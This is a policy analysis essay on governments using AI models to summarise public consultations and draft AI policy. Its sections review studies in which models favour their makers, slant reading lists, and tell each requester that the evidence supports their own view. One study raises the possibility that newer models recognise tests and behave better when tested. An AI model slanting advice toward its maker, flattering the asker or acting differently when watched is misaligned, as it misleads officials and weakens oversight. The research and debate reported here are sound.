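Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, criticised the method itself in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*. Attard-Frost pointed out that ISED had not published its prompts, its criteria for sorting answers or its procedures for human review, and had not explained why it needed four models. Respondents could not opt out of having the models process their answers, and ISED did not say whether any personal information had gone to the United States, where three of the four makers are based.

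Attard-Frost accepts the use of automation in large consultations if outsiders can trace and verify the results. The article is an opinion piece, and it identifies missing information rather than mistakes. A summary can be accurate even if the department doesn't publish its prompts. But the missing prompts matter more than the other gaps because they would show what officials had asked for. An official who entered "list the main concerns about regulation" would get a very different summary of the same answers from one who entered "list the main opportunities for growth".

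Like Geist, Attard-Frost thought the summary had turned real conflicts into a false consensus. Both wrote about the report within weeks of its publication, so they may have influenced each other.

### Models or officials?

None of this criticism shows that the models caused a slant. Officials made many of the choices that could have produced one, starting before they used any AI. They wrote the 26 questions, several of which assumed that Canada should have AI champions and adopt AI faster, and they allowed 30 days for answers. The minister picked the experts. More than 150 people and organisations signed an open letter objecting to the short timetable, the survey and the make-up of the task force, and the legal scholar Teresa Scassa called the process a "mad rush to a largely predetermined conclusion", as Attard-Frost relates. These complaints were about how the government had set up the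 consultation, so they would still apply if people had read every answer.

Officials could also have introduced a slant when they later edited the models' text. Governments published bland summaries of angry meetings long before language models existed. But models readily produce smooth, balanced prose, and ISED chose to use the pipeline's text partly because the pipeline could write that way. The smoothness that Geist noticed could have come from the models, the officials or both.

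To find out whether officials or the AI pipeline left out a disagreement about regulation, a researcher would need the prompts and the pipeline's unedited output. If that output described two camps and the published report described only one, officials removed the disagreement. If the output already described only one camp, the researcher could run the same prompts on other models to see whether they also described only one.

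Checking whether a model favours its maker would need a different test. A researcher could take the public answers that criticise OpenAI or ask for Canadian alternatives to Google, and compare how each of the four models sorts them. The researcher could do this from the dataset without ISED's help, but would have to guess the prompts. BetaKit, Geist and Attard-Frost did not try this test, and their criticism did not depend on it.

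### "AI for All"

BetaKit reports that Solomon's office had intended to present the strategy by the end of 2025, but it came out in 2026 under the name "AI for All". In a message in ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the minister refers to the more than 11,000 submissions and claims that the strategy reflects the respondents' voices, concerns and ambitions. The minister calls it the "pragmatic and prudent approach" that Canadians had asked for.

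If the models' summary made the public sound more enthusiastic about AI than it was, ministers also had figures that could correct that impression. The strategy reports, without naming a source, that 34% of Canadians consider AI good for society, 36% consider it harmful, and half see it as a threat to humanity. The first two figures are close to the even split in BetaKit's count. The figures probably come from an opinion poll, because ISED's summary of the consultation gives no percentages for people's opinions.

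Canada's AI strategy treats low trust mainly as an obstacle to the use of AI, which it plans to overcome with training, privacy and online safety laws, and stronger work on AI safety. It aims to raise the share of businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. It also promises to find capital for Canadian AI companies and to make the government a major customer, and it names Cohere as an example of a Canadian company that makes models.

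Cohere's model helped process the public consultation for a strategy that could benefit Cohere. The strategy's section on supporting companies like Cohere is titled "Scaling Canadian champions". Officials had already used that phrase as a heading in the consultation questionnaire, before there were any answers for the model to process, which is evidence against the idea that the model led to that support.

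## Experiments and surveys: do models lean, and do reviewers notice?

The critics of Canada's consultation did not test whether the four models had favoured their makers. In a controlled experiment, researchers can isolate this kind of effect by changing only one detail of a prompt, such as a company's name. Researchers have also tested whether people notice when a model's text leans one way, which matters because most staff-use rules rely on an official to check the output.

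### Estimates that favour AI

Impact assessments depend on estimates, and models' estimates tend to be skewed in AI's favour. Besides their salary test, Trabelsi and colleagues asked the same 11 models how many degrees and other qualifications particular American programmes had awarded in a given year. They gave the models details such as the type of institution, its region and, where available, the previous year's number. The researchers compared 304 yearly records for AI programmes with 304 for related subjects such as computer science and cybersecurity. Relative to the true numbers, the estimates for AI programmes were about 28% higher.

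The comparison subjects were also in computing, so general enthusiasm for technology cannot explain the gap. All 11 models, including mid-2026 versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, leaned the same way in both this test and the salary test.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The true number was zero in about a third of the records, and the gap was only about 15% among programmes with a record for the previous year. The researchers also switched off or minimised the models' reasoning and gave them no access to the web. An official estimating the cost of the hypothetical incident-reporting rule could let a model reason fully and search the web, and might get a better answer.

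Models do not always favour AI. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) examined both what models say about algorithms and human experts and which of the two they choose. It found no consistent bias. A ministry that asked a model whether software or inspectors should review incident reports could therefore get different answers depending on how it phrased the question.

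### Models and their makers

Finke and Casper measured favouritism on a scale where 0 means that a company's models treat it like any other company. A score of 1 would mean that they are as favourable as possible to their maker and as unfavourable as possible to everyone else. The scores were far below 1, even for the four companies whose models showed an effect:

| Company | Average of three models | Newest model tested |
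|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.130 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.048 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.037 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.031 |

The scores for Alibaba, Meta and Google were within about 0.01 of zero. Other models graded the answers on a scale of one to five, and on that scale xAI's score equals roughly 0.6 of a point and OpenAI's 0.14. The researchers checked whether graders favoured their own makers and found no sign that they did. GPT-4o, the model in Consult's public record, scored 0.032, or about 0.13 of a point.

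A difference of an eighth of a point would be hard to notice in one answer. It could still matter across thousands of answers if it were always in the same direction, but this experiment cannot show whether it would change how a model sorts them. Each prompt concerned a single news story, and a model has more opportunity to favor a company when writing a paragraph about it than when assigning an answer to one of twenty themes.

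Some of the 25 prompts were close to government work: two were for a summary of the story, one was about whether the company should face more regulation, and another was for policy proposals for regulators. The published scores are averages over all 25, including prompts about whether to cancel a subscription or leave a job at the company, so they do not show how large the effect is for summaries alone.

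The transcripts suggest one way favouritism could affect a consultation. Models sometimes doubted that a news story was real. A keyword search found such doubts in 22% of the Claude models' answers about Anthropic stories and 9% of their answers about other companies. If a respondent described a recent accident involving Claude, a Claude model might call it unverified but report a similar accident at another company as fact. Some Claude answers also warned the user that Anthropic had made the model, and no other model in the study gave such a warning.

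The newest model from each of the four companies was that company's least partial, but most of the differences between models from the same company were within the margin of error. Developers may be reducing the problem. Finke and Casper also consider it possible that newer models recognise tests and behave better in them, or that the pattern is a coincidence.

### Slanted reading lists

Officials may think it safer to ask a model for research than for an opinion. Betley and colleagues tested a similar request from a user choosing between an interesting job at one company and a better-paid, duller one at another. The user asked only for relevant research papers, with a two-sentence summary of each. The researchers varied the two companies, drawing from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

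All the Claude models tested described the research as more favourable to leaving a job when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user already worked there. The OpenAI models showed no bias, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. For Claude Fable 5, the researchers traced part of the effect to a 2001 paper on how employees can make dull jobs more interesting. The model cited the paper in 50% of its answers when Anthropic had made the offer, but in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. It also described the paper as more supportive of leaving when the offer came from Anthropic.

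This would be very hard for a reviewer to catch. An official who looked up the 2001 paper would find that it exists and that the summary is defensible. The slant appears only when someone compares many answers to nearly identical questions. A similar slant could appear if an official asked for studies on whether incident reporting makes industries safer, although Betley and colleagues did not test a policy question.

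Most models mentioned a possible bias in under 1% of their answers. Claude Fable 5 mentioned one in about 55% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 6% when the user already worked there. A mention would at least give the official a reason to look elsewhere, but the official still would not know which papers were missing.

In another experiment relevant to consultations, the researchers gave two AI agents a spreadsheet of questions, each with four candidate answers, and asked them to choose the best answer to each. A single model had written all the answers, but the spreadsheet attributed them at random to four different models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The agent running on Claude chose answers labelled as Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus more often than those labelled GPT-4o. OpenAI's agent did the reverse on one of the two sets of questions, although OpenAI's models had shown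 no bias in the job test.

Telling the agents to be fair removed the bias from Claude's agent but not from OpenAI's. Telling them to load only the question and answer columns removed it from both. A ministry could do the same by deleting respondents' names before a model reads their answers. This would work well for short answers from the public, but poorly for a forty-page submission in which OpenAI describes its own products.

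Betley and colleagues warn against using their tests to rank companies. They developed most of the tests on Claude models, so the tests are more likely to expose weaknesses in Claude than in other models.

### Submissions written with AI

Companies, campaigners and members of the public can all use models to write to a ministry. If the ministry's model prefers text written by models, people who write for themselves could be at a disadvantage. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested for this preference using descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had one description by a person and others by models. A model then saw one description of each kind and chose which item to recommend. The researchers showed every pair in both orders.

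The table gives the percentage of choices that favoured the AI-written description:

| Type of text | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Film summaries | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The comparison with people matters because the AI-written descriptions might be better. People preferred GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, so quality may explain part of the result. It does not explain the models' preference on product descriptions, where they disagreed strongly with people. But the human choices came from only 13 research assistants, with six working on each type of text. There was also no gap between models and people on GPT-3.5's film summaries.

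*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analyses the same data to test whether models also prefer their own writing to that of other models. The five models that chose between the texts had also written them, so Żatuchin could compare how often each model chose its own text with how often it chose the others'. After adjusting for some models writing more attractive text and some choosers liking AI text more, the extra preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, which includes zero. The analysis would almost certainly have detected an effect of five points, but could easily have missed one of two or three.

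A ministry could not remove this preference by switching to another company's model, because the models shared it. But both results come from old models, the newest from 2024, and neither involved consultation answers. The models also had to pick a winner, whereas a tool like Consult assigns every answer to a theme, so a well-written answer does not push out a clumsy one. The preference would matter more if an official asked a model to choose the ten most useful submissions for a minister to read.

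AI assistance may also change how human readers see writers and their views, which is the subject of *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026). Officials who read every answer themselves could therefore still misjudge a respondent who had used AI.

Żatuchin's re-analysis also found that the order of the two texts often decided a model's choice, regardless of who wrote them. In the 27 runs with suitable records, order alone decided the choice for a median of 40% of items. One model picked whichever text came first 92% of the time. If a ministry asked such a model to choose between a three-day and a thirty-day deadline, the answer could depend on which option was listed first. Asking again with the options reversed would reveal this with little extra effort.

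The risk may be greater if officials reuse a model's own output. Żatuchin applied the same test to a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which models answered questions using two passages, one found by search and one written by a model. The models did favour their own passages, by about 15 points. Such a passage also repeats claims the model would make anyway, so the models may be favouring those claims more than their own writing. In either case, a model that wrote a background note on AI incidents might give that note too much weight when it later summarises the evidence.

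### Questions about AI regulation

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tested what models write about political issues when not asked to take a side. The researchers collected 3,916 writing requests, such as "write a blog about", and 212 issues, including AI regulation, from real conversations with chatbots. They combined each issue with 1,000 of the requests and sampled five responses per prompt from each of eight models. They then used another model to classify each response as for, against or neutral.

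GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, took a consistent position on 180 of the issues, and that position was positive or negative on 111 of those 180. But "the societal impact of AI" was among the five issues on which it was most consistently neutral. The paper's main text gives no separate result for AI regulation.

The neutral essays are consistent with the findings of Trabelsi and colleagues, because a model can list the benefits and harms of AI evenly in an essay and still give inflated figures when asked for a number. A reviewer who judges a briefing by its balanced tone might miss the inflated figures.

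All eight models had very similar biases, so a ministry that compares two companies' models may miss a slant they share. The largest differences concerned Chinese politics, where the Chinese model Qwen was much less critical than the others. Comparing models would therefore be more useful on subjects where their makers' interests or circumstances differ.

When the researchers also asked GPT-4o-mini for texts with a specified slant, it wrote consistently positive texts on 167 of the 212 issues and consistently negative ones on 197. An official who asks for a paper on why short reporting deadlines are a burden will probably get one, whatever the model's default position. In ordinary drafting, the official's wording may therefore influence the text more than the model's bias does.

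These models date from 2024, and writing a blog post is a different task from summarising what other people have written. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) is even less like office work, because it uses models as players in a game about regulation. This tests how they behave in an assigned role, but it is weak evidence of how they would brief a minister.

### Writing with a biased assistant

Most staff-use rules make a person responsible for the final text. This safeguard is weaker if the tool has changed that person's mind before they check it.

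*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 participants. The researchers had people write about a public issue while an AI assistant, designed to favour one side, suggested how to finish their sentences. In a survey afterwards, people's own opinions had moved towards that side, and most had not noticed the bias. The issues included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

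PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that biased suggestions shifted users' views by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who accepted none of them. Warning people about the bias did not help, as Scientific American also reported. A department therefore could not rule out AI influence by showing that the final draft contained none of the AI's words. The Commission's ban on copying a model's output into public documents would not prevent this influence either.

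*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. More than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society, and those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to agree with the assistant in their text as people who wrote without AI. Mor Naaman of Cornell University worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

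*Reactive Writers* (2026) examines how AI assistants come to influence people as they write, and reviews earlier evidence that people who write with an assistant take mental shortcuts. Training Journal's advice to write a briefing without AI first makes sense if people start responding to suggestions before they have worked out their own position.

The effect could be weaker among officials than among the participants. A specialist in AI policy may have firmer views on the subject than a member of the public has on standardised tests, and will usually discuss a draft with colleagues. The assistants were also deliberately biased, probably more strongly than an ordinary office tool would be on AI regulation. On the other hand, the participants had no deadline and were not writing for a minister, and those pressures could make the effect stronger among officials.

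Fisher and colleagues tested something closer to a government decision in *Biased LLMs can influence political decision-making* (2025). Participants talked to a chatbot with a partisan slant and then, in one task, divided a city budget as if they were its mayor. Their choices moved towards the chatbot's side, even when they supported the opposite party. People who knew more about AI seemed slightly less affected. The participants were members of the public playing a role, but real officials make similar choices about spending on schools or policing.

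### Ben Green's argument against relying on review

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. Studies suggest that people using algorithms struggle to judge when the algorithm is wrong, so they follow bad advice and override good advice.

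Green also objects that such policies can do harm. A requirement for human review makes a faulty tool look safe, which helps an agency justify adopting it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error. Green would require agencies, before adopting a tool, to show evidence that their form of oversight works and then seek public approval.

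The paper predates ChatGPT and is mainly about algorithms that inform decisions on individuals, such as those that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In some respects the argument is stronger for consultation summaries, because a judge can look at the defendant's file, whereas an official would have to read thousands of answers to see what a summary had left out. The European Ombudsman had a similar worry about the Commission's tools.

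Experiments on simple judgements support Green up to a point. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI that the researchers had made biased. They changed their answer about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and almost never when it agreed. That is a lot for an AI with a known bias, but people still usually kept their own judgement. They had made it before seeing the AI's answer, whereas a reviewer usually sees the AI's answer first.

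People can also correct a tool's output when they see it before making their own judgment. The Scottish reviewers changed Consult's choices for 40% of answers, but they had each original answer in front of them. A minister reading a two-page summary of all the answers doesn't have the originals to check it against.

Warnings sometimes help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) told some participants in a medical task how often the AI was right and others how often it was wrong. Stressing the errors made people less likely to follow incorrect suggestions and to adopt the AI's bias themselves. This seems to conflict with the failed warnings in the Cornell experiments, but the tasks were different. A warned person can look for errors in a medical suggestion, but an argument for one side of a debate can be accurate in every detail. If that explains the difference,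 a warning would help officials catch invented facts more than slanted emphasis.

A more specific warning may reduce a model's influence on opinions too. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. It persuaded them less if they had first read that its training data was skewed towards the party they opposed. This suggests that telling officials about a model maker's commercial interest could make them more sceptical, although the researchers tested a warning about party bias rather than commercial interest.

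The warning also had a drawback, because it made people more resistant to advice that was probably good. ChatGPT had instructions to stay truthful and was defending views that most academic economists share. A minister who learns that an OpenAI model summarised a consultation on AI might likewise distrust an accurate summary, since a warning doesn't identify what, if anything, is wrong.

Green's argument therefore applies best when a reader sees a long summary without the originals and the possible error is one of emphasis, as is often the case in AI policy. It is weaker when a reviewer can compare one short answer with one label. The staff-use rules generally call for human review without distinguishing between the two cases.

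### How many officials use generative AI

Audits more often count AI systems than the people who use them. In July 2025 the US Government Accountability Office reported in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* that 11 agencies had listed 282 uses of generative AI in 2024, up from 32 the year before. Officials also told the auditors that they had difficulty keeping their policies on appropriate use up to date. Britain's National Audit Office found in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024) that 37% of the 87 public bodies in its survey had deployed some kind of AI.

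Neither figure measures how many officials use a chatbot. One inventory entry can represent a tool that 20 people have tried or one that 20,000 use every day. The count can also rise because agencies change what they choose to report, even if staff do nothing differently.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, surveyed 938 public service professionals. *Generative AI is already widespread in the public sector* (Bright, Enock and colleagues, 2024) reports that 22% of them were using generative AI and 45% knew of its use in their area of work. Only 32% thought their workplace had clear guidance, while 61% trusted the output.

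The high level of trust is a concern for any rule that depends on scepticism. But the respondents worked in fields such as health, education, social work and the emergency services, and few would have been drafting policy. The survey is also too old to describe current use. Britain has since published its AI Playbook and trained many civil servants, so officials there probably know more about the rules now, though course attendance does not show how many follow them.

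None of these figures measures unapproved use. An agency's inventory cannot list a tool the agency does not know about, such as the free ChatGPT account behind Kingsland's ordinance. Staff may be reluctant to admit breaking a rule, so a survey would have to be anonymous and would probably still give too low a number. Records of visits to chatbot websites from office computers would help, but would miss officials who use their own phones.

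Useful data for AI policy would cover the few hundred or few thousand officials in each government who work on AI rules, and would show which models they use and for which tasks. Neither audit collected this, and the Turing survey asked about public services in general.

### Testing the reviewers

The studies above show that a company's name can change a model's answer and that a slanted assistant can change a person's opinion, but not that a model's bias has changed any actual policy. A ministry's instructions may weaken the bias, officials may correct it, and ministers also listen to lobbyists, colleagues and the press. None of the experiments above had working officials check a slanted summary of a real consultation.

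A government could run that experiment cheaply. It could take an old consultation that officials had read in full and prepare two summaries, one accurate and one that left out a demand made by 300 of the 4,000 respondents. Two groups of officials would each check one version under normal time limits, with access to the original answers, and then recommend a policy.

The number who noticed the missing demand would show how well human review catches omissions. The difference between the two groups' recommendations would show whether the omission mattered. If almost everyone missed it but both groups recommended the same thing, the review would have failed without affecting the policy advice. If the recommendations differed, the government would know roughly how large a slant its process could let through.

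## Is the silence a gap? The arguments and the possible rules

The main American, European, British and Canadian rules on staff use of AI add no extra safeguards when staff use it to work on AI policy. One defence of that silence is that officials' general duties already cover the problem, and another is that governments only need to publish how they used AI. The opposing argument is that AI policy needs its own rule because the tool or its maker has a stake in the result.

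### The case for relying on general duties

An official who signs a briefing answers for it, whether the first draft came from a model, a consultant or a junior colleague. A slanted briefing on AI incident reports already falls short of the duty to be accurate, so a special rule would mostly add paperwork. The rule's scope would also be hard to define. AI companies have a stake in copyright, electricity prices, planning law and corporation tax, so a rule for "AI policy" would either leave these out arbitrarily or cover a large part of government.

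Detailed rules also go out of date, and a rule written for a particular tool can do so within months. In summer 2025 the British government was promoting Redbox, its own chatbot for officials, which had more than 6,000 users. By October it was winding Redbox down, partly because many departments had free access to Microsoft's Copilot, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*.

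The British government mostly relies on general duties. Tech Policy Press' *Governments are using AI to draft legislation* reports that a government spokesperson said guidelines and audits keep the use of AI responsible. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports from a freedom of information request that the Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to verify AI output and does not centrally track the use of AI in policy documents.

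The weakness of this approach is that officials can only correct a slant they notice. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign and research group in Germany and Switzerland, read guidance from several governments and EU bodies and found that it usually calls for human oversight without specifying what a reviewer should do.

The group also asked a model to answer two invented emails about a hearing on AI regulation. One was written as if from the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left German politician, and supported strong regulation. The other was written as if from the office of Friedrich Merz, a centre-right one, and raised concerns about the burden on companies. Both asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The reply to Esken's office said that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and the reply to Merz's said that it favoured caution, with "medium" confidence each time. The test was small,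 and similar changes to other prompts did not always have such an effect.

An official who saw only one of the replies would have had no reason to doubt it. But the model was agreeing with whoever was asking, and it might do the same on other subjects, such as fishing quotas. A general instruction to ask the question from both sides would have exposed the problem, so the test is a better argument for making the general duties more specific than for adding a rule about AI policy.

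Errors that many officials share are a more serious problem for general duties. Suppose 40 officials each accept a slightly exaggerated cost estimate from the same model. Each may have checked it reasonably, and only someone comparing all 40 documents would see that they contain the same kind of error. A ministry that does not record where its staff used AI could not find those documents.

### The case for disclosure

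A government could let staff use any model, provided it published the model's name, the prompts and the source material so that others could repeat the work. The Consultation Institute, which offers guidance and training on public consultation, roughly agrees. It thinks AI can improve consultations if authorities use sound methods and are open about them.

Canada's consultation on its AI strategy shows that outsiders can use published data to check a government's summaries. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) used the public's answers to test ISED's summaries of two topics, education and public trust, with roughly 2,500 to 2,750 respondents each. Software converted every respondent's text and every sentence of the summary into numbers that represent meaning. A respondent's "coverage" was the similarity between their text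 and the closest of the summary's six sentences.

Average coverage was 8% to 9% lower than if ISED had printed the texts of six random respondents instead of a summary. The summary covered critics of AI least. On public trust, Mahajan classed 88% of a group that distrusted technology and its oversight as excluded from the summary, but nobody in a group that wanted to build public trust in AI.

Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Respondents counted as "excluded" if their coverage was more than one standard deviation below average, which is true of about 16% of people in any bell-shaped distribution, so the overall exclusion rates of 16.9% and 15.3% are unsurprising. The differences between groups are more informative, but not all of them fit the pattern. Half of a group that wanted transparency and regulation counted as excluded, while a group sceptical of AI in education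 was almost fully covered. Respondents probably also write more like one another than like officials, which would favour the random texts.

Mahajan blames the way models summarise, but did not test human-written summaries of the same answers. The audit is good evidence that the summaries represented some critics poorly, but much weaker evidence that the models caused this.

The audit also came two months after ISED published its report. Disclosure may reveal a slant only when it is too late to change the decision, and only if someone outside government looks for it.

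Disclosure is harder still to apply to ministers' and officials' private research. *New Scientist* obtained seven ChatGPT prompts from Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. In one, Kyle, whose responsibilities included AI, asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt it. There is no evidence that the answer affected policy. According to AlgorithmWatch, the government rejected later, broader requests as "vexatious".

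Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often spent an hour or two a day using chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure ideas. His ministry told AlgorithmWatch that he had not used AI chatbots as a minister. A disclosure rule would have to specify whether thinking about policy with a chatbot counts as official use.

### The case for a separate rule

When a ministry uses a model to write AI policy, the model supplies some of the content, and its maker stands to gain or lose from the result. Many other governments may be using the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared scoring method can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements, because everyone fails in the same cases. In the same way, twenty governments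 could each sensibly pick the most accurate model and all write the same loophole into their rules on AI incidents.

Few people, if any, seem to have proposed a staff-use rule specifically for AI policy. Lazar and Manuali (2024) come close in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, but they want a wider limit. Stone explains in *Preprint* that they would keep language models out of formal democratic decision-making altogether but welcome their use in informal public debate. Task-specific rules are at least practical, since Irish departments already have one for parliamentary answers.

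One objection is that officials have drafted laws about software in Microsoft Word for decades, although Microsoft has a stake in those laws. The comparison fails once an official asks Copilot, inside Word, to draft the clause, because Copilot can then suggest a definition of "software", which Word on its own does not do.

A web search engine is a closer comparison. An official who uses Google to research how to regulate Google is reading pages chosen and ranked by a company with a stake in the outcome. This weakens the claim that AI models raise a completely new problem. Still, search results show who wrote each page, and the official can see that the pages disagree. A model merges its sources into one answer, so a slant is harder to spot.

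A rule could partly avoid the problem of deciding what counts as AI policy if, like conflict-of-interest law, it depended on who is affected. It would apply when a decision would materially affect the model's maker, which would cover copyright and data centres. But it would not address the general tilt towards AI that Trabelsi and colleagues found, which does not depend on the maker's interests. A government worried about that tilt would still need a rule based on subject, and would have to accept some arbitrary boundaries.

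### Would several companies' models cancel out each other's bias?

Using models from different makers should help with favouritism, but less with biases the models share, like those Röttger and colleagues found. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were known. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

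With errors that closely related, averaging achieves little. If *k* models make errors of the same typical size and *r* is the correlation between each pair, the typical error of their average, as a fraction of one model's error, is:

√((1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) ÷ *k*)

For three models and a correlation of 0.78, this is about 0.92, so averaging reduces the random part of the error by only 8%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent. Averaging does not reduce a constant bias that all three models share.

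Evidence from forecasting probably overstates the problem of shared errors in consultations. If an event that had a 20% chance happens, every sensible forecaster's estimate will turn out too low, so even forecasters who have never met will make related errors. Sorting consultation answers involves less of this unavoidable error, because the evidence is usually on the page. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) also shows that findings of excessive agreement between models depend on assumptions about how independent models would behave, and on the choice of models and questions.

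The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) is more directly relevant. The tool assigns a theme to an answer only if most of the models in a group agree, which improved its performance, especially in ranking the themes. But the evaluation measured agreement with human analysts and did not test for a slant towards AI companies. Majority voting is also risky in AI policy, because two models with the same slant would outvote a third without it.

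### Gradual disempowerment

Some writers worry less about biased advice than about governments coming to depend on AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve people partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and enforce laws. If AI takes over this work, elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law says. Public consultations might lose their influence, and reviewing the AI's decisions might require more AI.

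Competition is enough to cause this, even if no model has aims of its own, because governments and companies that keep people involved would fall behind those that do not. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become irreversible and even lead to human extinction.

Their chapter on states does not discuss staff-use rules or treat policy about AI separately. Their argument depends on how much of the work people still do, so even an accurate, unbiased AI summary of views on fishing quotas would be part of the problem. The argument therefore gives more support to rules requiring human reading than to rules on disclosure or choice of vendors, which would leave the models doing the work. It also implies that a human-only rule would be hard to keep, since other governments could move faster without one.

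The argument could be extended to AI policy in particular. Laws about AI are one of the main ways a government could slow its own dependence on AI, so it may be especially important for people to keep control of those laws.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario is too deterministic because Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the problem but neglect feedback that would slow it, such as social conflict and organised opposition. The British copyright consultation supports this objection to some extent. Creative workers and companies objected in large numbers and the government dropped its preferred option, although in that case people had read the responses.

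Other critics reply that people could keep their wealth and influence through shares in AI companies and taxes on them. Kulveit answers in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that each remedy is reasonable by itself but relies on another institution staying under human control. States can regulate the economy, for example, but they too would depend less on people. This is a fair reply to anyone who relies on one safeguard, but it does not show that all the safeguards would fail together. A staff-use rule could at most slow one small part of the process.

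### Five possible clauses

A government that wanted to fill the gap could choose among at least five clauses, or combine them:

| Clause | Possible wording | Failure it would catch | Failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only reading | Officials must read and sort every answer to a consultation on AI without AI tools. | A model's slant in sorting or summarising | Officials' own slant, and a model's slant in later drafting |
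| Several makers | Models from at least two makers must sort the answers, and an official must read every answer on which they differ. | Favouritism towards one maker | Biases that the models share |
| Random sample | Officials who have not seen the model's choices must sort a random sample and publish the comparison. | Large miscounts, whatever their cause | Small miscounts and rare proposals |
| Public log | The department must publish the model's name, the prompts and the unedited output. | Leading prompts, and edits that hide disagreement | Any slant that nobody outside looks for |
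| Vendor exclusion | Staff may not use a company's model on a decision that mainly affects that company. | Favouritism in a case about one company | Slants in rules that affect every developer |

Human-only reading takes the most staff time. An earlier version of the British government's page about Consult, which Sobieski quotes on a mailing list, estimated that 30,000 responses take about 25 analysts three months, or 400 responses per analyst per month. At that rate, ten analysts could handle the 4,000 answers on AI incident reports in a month, which would be a small delay in making a law. But 300,000 responses would take the same team more than six years, and campaigners can now produce submissions with AI. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Tech Policy Press that government services "are easily flooded with requests". The clause would need a limit on the number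 of responses, above which officials could use a sample.

A ban that also covered research and drafting would slow officials down, and they would be working without AI while the companies they regulate used it to analyse every draft. AI might also change faster than officials could write rules for it. Having people read consultation responses doesn't guarantee that a government will act on them either. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined three governments' consultations on AI and concluded that policymakers were not really listening to citizens' concerns.

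The OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026) describes a compromise one government has tried, in which AI helped staff review and summarise the responses but people still read and checked every one. Most of the work of reading remains, but officials have a chance to find what the summary left out.

Running a second company's model costs little in computing, since Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses for £240. The greater demand is on staff time. The Department for Transport found that small changes to a prompt affected its results, and that it had to rework the prompts and repeat its tests when it changed models. Using models from two companies would double this work, and staff would also have to read the answers on which the models differed.

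Publishing every prompt would be impractical. Redbox alone handled 30,000 messages a week, many of which might have revealed unfinished policy, and officials who expected publication might switch to AI tools on their own phones. A log limited to published consultation reports would avoid most of these problems.

Excluding a vendor's model is easy if staff have another one. But Britain's Ministry of Justice has a deal to give 2,500 civil servants ChatGPT, according to AlgorithmWatch, so those working on a case about OpenAI might need a new contract or permission to use another department's tool. They would also need to know whose model is behind each tool, which they can't tell from a name like Consult.

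### How large a sample?

Officials cannot rely on a model's own probabilities to choose which answers to check. The Department for Transport found that its model assigned a probability close to 1 to every choice it made, even when human reviewers thought the choice was wrong. Officials can instead check a random sample, which does not depend on those probabilities.

Suppose 40% of the 10,000 people who answered a consultation on AI wanted stricter rules, but a tool reports 27%, an undercount of 13 percentage points. Officials sort a random sample themselves, without seeing the tool's choices, and compare their percentage with the tool's. The number of answers they need is:

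*n* = ((1.96√(*a*(1 − *a*)) + 1.28√(*b*(1 − *b*))) ÷ (*b* − *a*))²

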